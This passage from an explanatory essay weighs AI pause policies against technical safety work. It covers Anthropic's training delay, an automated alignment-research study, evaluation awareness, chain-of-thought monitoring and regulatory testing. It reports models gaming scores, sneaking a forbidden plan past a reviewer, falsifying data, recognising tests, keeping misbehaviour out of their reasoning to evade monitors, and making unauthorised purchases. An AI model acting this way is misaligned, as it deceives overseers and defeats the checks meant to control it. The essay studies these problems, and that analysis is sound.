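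Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year ago. The actual loss is smaller because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments.

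Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody else saw the original date. The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something. Because the delay had already been disclosed, the announcement of 30 November looks less like a new sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors did not seem to expect serious losses, but the rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the shares at the close.

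Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. The wait would reduce four generations a year to about 3.5 if each model took three months to build, or 12 to about eight if each took one month. Work on alignment and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Some work has both kinds of benefit. Teaching a model to notice its own mistakes, for example, would make it safer and more useful. No outside evaluator checks these decisions, so the rule is mainly a way for the company to learn how a wait would work in practice.

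### What AI has in common with the successes

Frontier AI resembles the earlier cases in some ways that made restraint possible and differs in others.

| Case | Few producers | Money at stake | Could outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Yes | Little | Yes, once someone published |
| Nuclear tests | Yes | Little | Yes, except for small underground tests |
| Gain-of-function research | Yes | Little | Mainly through grant records |
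| Edited embryos | No | Little until recently | Usually only after a birth |
| Encryption | No | A lot | Hardly ever |
| Frontier AI | Yes | A great deal | They can see data centres, but not what the chips are doing |

The small number of leading developers makes agreement easier, as it did among biologists and nuclear powers. Some experts in AI are also alarmed by their own field. In 1974 the biologists who asked for a stop wanted to do the experiments themselves, and in 2026 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Their alarm can influence the companies because the companies need them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior safety staff who had left OpenAI, and quotes Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, who thinks more researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

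The biologists gave up very little, however. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its share sale in November and has to answer to investors who expect better models. Freedman thinks the length of future pauses will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. So far the companies have mostly stopped for days or weeks, often with a repair to finish, and have kept selling products meanwhile. That record makes another short pause believable, but it gives much less support for a halt of several years, when companies might have no repair to make and investors would see rivals abroad catching up.

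A forbidden training run is also harder to detect than a bomb exploding in the air. Governments could narrow this gap by registering chips and inspecting data centres, although small experiments would remain about as hard to detect as small underground explosions were in 1958. The financial incentive to build stronger models is harder to deal with. If a law bound every developer, none would have to fear losing customers to a rival, but they would all still give up the profits from stronger models and would have reason to lobby for the law's repeal.

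## Technical safety and governance compared

A law that stopped every frontier developer would give researchers more time, but it would not make the next model safe. They would still have to work out how to make it safe, and governments would need a way to tell whether they had succeeded. People disagree about whether to put the research or the rules first.

On the technical-first view, the main task is to make AI models safe through research on how to train, monitor and test them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes this view. It describes aligning the model itself as the main way to avoid harm from misalignment, and adds that "there is no substitute for this".

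On the governance-first view, the main task is to shape the rules and institutions around the models. Its supporters may agree on little else. Narayanan and Kapoor would let developers continue, while MIRI's researchers want them to stop. Few people would do only technical work or only governance work. Anthropic, for example, does alignment research and campaigns for laws. The disagreement over which should take priority matters when a funder has to choose between funding another alignment researcher and another treaty lawyer, or a government has to decide what a pause is for.

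### What each kind of work supplies

Carlsmith's essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* names three abilities that a civilisation needs to handle advanced AI. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. A country with all three would recognise that it could not yet develop the next model safely, hold off, and continue once safety research had made it possible.

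Technical and governance work contribute to all three.

| Ability | What technical work supplies | What governance supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress | Better training methods and monitoring | Time, money, and stronger defences in the wider world |
| Risk evaluation | Tests, and tools for examining a model's internal workings | Access for outside testers and duties to report |
| Capability restraint | Ways to verify what chips are doing | Laws, treaties and inspections |

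Carlsmith counts protecting the wider world from a rogue AI as safety progress. By that definition, the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend belongs in the same category as alignment research, although their spending priorities would be very different from his.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

"AI safety is not a model property", a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, starts its argument with misuse, where a model often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. An attacker can also divide a crime into harmless requests, such as one for a summary of somebody's public profiles and another for a friendly message. Only the attacker's own program, which combines the answers, contains the plan.

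In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A developer could give the model more context, such as access to the user's personal files, but a hacker who tricked the model could then steal them. They still see some value in alignment training, which has reduced harmful and biased output and deters casual attackers.

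They extend the argument to misaligned AI. An organisation, they say, would give a system important work only after it had done well at less important work, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be given important work. They call deception by a model "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can examine a model's internals, and defences outside the model would remain in place even if it were misaligned.

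The argument is convincing for misuse. For misalignment, OpenAI's system card provides a rough check, because it compares two models with and without the same safeguard, a policy that told the model when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI gave the models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and recorded how often they did something harmful or unauthorised, such as making a purchase nobody had approved.

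| Model | Harmful or unauthorised outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy alone more than halved Sol's rate, while replacing Sol with Astra, without the policy, cut it by about four-fifths. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model's surroundings matter, but in these tests the choice of model mattered more. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

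### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI spent years on the mathematics of alignment, but in 2020 it reported that its main line of research had largely failed. In January 2024 Bourgon announced that the institute would put policy and public communication ahead of research because it considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. It wanted governments to agree on a halt, and its staff later wrote the draft agreement.

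The institute argues, roughly, that companies will probably build superintelligence fairly soon unless someone stops them. In its view, nobody understands neural networks well enough to be confident that a system will keep the goals it is given as it becomes far more capable. Researchers in other fields learn from failure, but on this view an alignment method that works on weak systems gets its first real test on one that could kill everyone if the method fails. If this is right, another alignment researcher can achieve little before superintelligence is built, and working to delay it makes more sense.

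The conclusion depends on the words "in time". A halt of several decades would give alignment research a much better chance, so if the institute's policy succeeded, it would remove one of the institute's main reasons for putting research second.

Carlsmith supports restraint but disagrees with advocates who want the field to nearly abandon technical work. He thinks such work is well worth doing even if alignment is difficult, especially work on AI systems that can safely do alignment research, because human researchers are too few and too slow. He is just as critical of people who rule out restraint. He writes that if they admit safety might take longer than a race allows, then "our plan is to die" in those cases.

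### Automated alignment research

If AI systems can do alignment research, much more of it could be finished before the deadline than MIRI expects. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models that help build their successors could help alignment researchers as much. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a file or web page).

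For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After another model checked the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests. The agents then shared their scores and tried again.

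The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A rise from 40% to 70% therefore counts as 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Because this mean is a root of the shares' product, a method that solved two tests but left a third unchanged scored zero. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

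The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also improved results on a test the agents never saw and, in nearly all cases, in Petri, a program that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%. At the study's rates, five agents cost at most $960 in model use over 48 hours ($4 an hour each), and one researcher cost up to $1,200 over eight hours ($150 an hour).

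The comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so is partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. Most of the models were also small, with two to seven billion parameters, although the agents had some success with models of 32 and 72 billion.

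Another experiment came closer to what a laboratory would need. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and brought its alignment score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. This result is weaker evidence than the hidden tests in the main study, because Sonnet was trying to raise the Opus model's score in Petri, and Petri also produced the final figures.

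A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. A few agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating, but the agents did not try hard to hide it, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

The most important limit is that the agents need a test to improve against. Anthropic's blog titles the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's phrase "well-characterized" is more accurate, because a failure that nobody has seen yet has no test. Chen and colleagues cite Aleksandr Bowkis and others, who argue that automated researchers could be dangerous on work that only human judgement can assess, because people might miss their errors. Some failures may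 also appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment on them would take days instead of half an hour.

The study is good evidence that a shortage of human researchers need not hold alignment back. It only partly answers MIRI, which mainly fears a failure that first appears in a system stronger than any that researchers have tested.

### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, describes evaluation awareness as a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported awareness in 1% to 2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. Covert misbehaviour rose when researchers suppressed the awareness and fell when they added it. This suggests that awareness changes what the model does, so it is stronger evidence than a model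 remarking that it might be in a test. Chinese developers have the same problem. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, published by The Next Web, reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research gave the model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness.

Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at Astra's highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of samples included a statement that it might be in a test. According to the system card, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or that it was misaligned, given the short testing period and how often Astra's output mentioned a possible test. This conclusion is narrower than the one Rodriguez attributes to the testers.

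Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute does not know whether Astra carried out its simulated attacks because it suspected they were simulated. If so, Astra might behave better on a real network. Relying on that would be risky, because models from other companies have taken unauthorised actions in real incidents after wrongly stating that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

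A system that could tell which tasks mattered might do the unimportant ones perfectly, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that bad systems will fail at unimportant work.

### What a model writes down

Developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. When a model plans to cheat, the plan often appears in this text, where another model can detect and flag it.

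Monitoring a model's reasoning works less well with Astra. OpenAI asked its models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model with that much control could keep evidence of misbehavior out of its reasoning. Astra can also do harder tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. It sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, but the tests do not establish that it does so without being asked. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning inside unrelated text.

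The change makes some of the evidence for Astra's better alignment harder to interpret. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own offices, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. But the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, where Astra tends to write less that would reveal it. Missing evidence could therefore explain part of the drop in flags. The office tests are more reassuring on this point because they counted outcomes, such as unapproved purchases.

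OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accepts that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. The company is looking into monitoring the network's internal activity, and promises not to let monitoring degrade past an unspecified limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment.

### An obedient model with a few owners

Suppose technical research succeeds completely, and a model does exactly what its five owners intend. It is aligned by the usual definition, yet the owners could order it to spy on a whole country or help them seize power. Better alignment would only make the model carry out these orders more reliably, whereas human officials and soldiers sometimes refuse such orders. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment depends on how much that refusal matters. Narayanan and Kapoor expect harms such as the concentration of power to come from people and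 organisations that use AI to advance their own interests, as the owners would in this case.

A technical-first researcher could answer that developers should train the model to refuse serious crimes, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose. That would help against ordinary customers, but the owners control the training and could remove the refusal. Someone outside the company would have to know who is allowed to retrain the model and check what they had changed. Researchers could help by developing methods to detect hidden loyalties in a model, but an auditor needs a legal right to use those methods.

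Giving everybody a copy of the model would end the five owners' monopoly, but it would also let any user order an attack. Stopping development might not help either. Carlsmith worries that international restraint would centralise AI development, and a treaty that allowed only one approved project could produce a model with a few owners.

### Good laws without good tests

Now suppose the law lets an honest, well-funded regulator forbid the release of any dangerous model, but nobody can tell whether a model is safe. Carlsmith favours a law of this kind. Developers would have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and could not proceed until a neutral third party certified that they met clear standards. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that company safety policies and regulations such as the EU AI Act already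 rely on evaluations.

Let d be the share of training attempts that produce a dangerous model, and c the chance that the tests catch one. If every safe model passes, the chance that an approved model is dangerous is

d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + 1 − d].

The table shows three cases: the tests catch 90% of dangerous models; they catch 45%, because the models recognise half of the tests and behave well in those; or they catch none.

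| Share of attempts that produce a dangerous model (d) | Tests catch 90% | Tests catch 45% | Tests catch none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| 50% | 9% | 35% | 50% |
| 95% | 66% | 91% | 95% |

In the last column, approval doesn't indicate whether a model is safe, so the regulator can reduce the risk only by refusing every model, including the safe ones. In the bottom row, strict tests don't make up for poor alignment methods. Even if the tests catch nine in ten dangerous models, two-thirds of the approved ones are dangerous, because so few models are safe. If developers can ignore the regulator, the risk is d however good the tests are.

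The real figures could be worse if a developer keeps retraining a model until it passes. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog recommends a trial-and-error approach with about half a dozen separate safeguards, called bumpers. It acknowledges that using the same tests repeatedly creates selection pressure that undermines them. The approach also gives up on highly confident arguments for safety, which a law like Carlsmith's would require.

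Some measures don't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is. An inspector can enforce a limit on computing power by counting chips, though the limit also stops harmless models. A hospital's backups are useful whichever model an attacker has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers can act too early or wait too long, much as in the Collingridge dilemma.

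Laws can also make the tests better. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought for only two of its three days of testing, and it had no access to Sol's, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for comparison. A statute could give testers a month with the new model and full access to the previous one. They would then have time to build more realistic tests, though a model could still recognise that it was being tested.

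### How people would spend a pause

Under the delay rule, another month of waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls fast enough, so the value of a pause depends on what people do during it. Someone who puts technical work first would spend it on alignment research and would want the rules to allow experiments. Many useful experiments are small. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, half an hour on one chip is about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. If each of the 1,601 attempts in Chen and colleagues' main study used that much, the total would be about 10²¹, a tenth of the level at which the draft agreement requires approval for a single run. The hardwired pause would restrict this work more, because it would confine such training to special research sites.

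Agents could work through the ten known failures in 20 days if each took no more than 48 hours. Most of a six-month pause would be left for slower work, such as discovering failures that have no test yet, building tests that models don't recognise, and learning to monitor models without relying on what they write. People would probably have to do more of this work themselves, since an agent cannot use a shared score to check whether it has found the right problem. Automated research would therefore shorten the necessary pause by less than one would expect from its speed.

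Narayanan and Kapoor would not ask for a pause, but their programme could benefit from one. Hospitals could finish their upgrades before attackers obtained a stronger model, and legislators could pass audit and reporting laws before they went out of date. MIRI's researchers would want officials to register chips and begin inspections in the first months, because a pause that nobody can verify may collapse before the research is finished.

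These plans mostly need different people, so a country could pursue all of them at once, but they conflict over which training to permit. Alignment researchers need to train models, and an inspector has to distinguish their work from training that makes models more capable. Anthropic makes that distinction itself for its 14-day wait, but rival countries are unlikely to trust each other to make it, so a treaty would need reviewers who understood the research well enough to decide.
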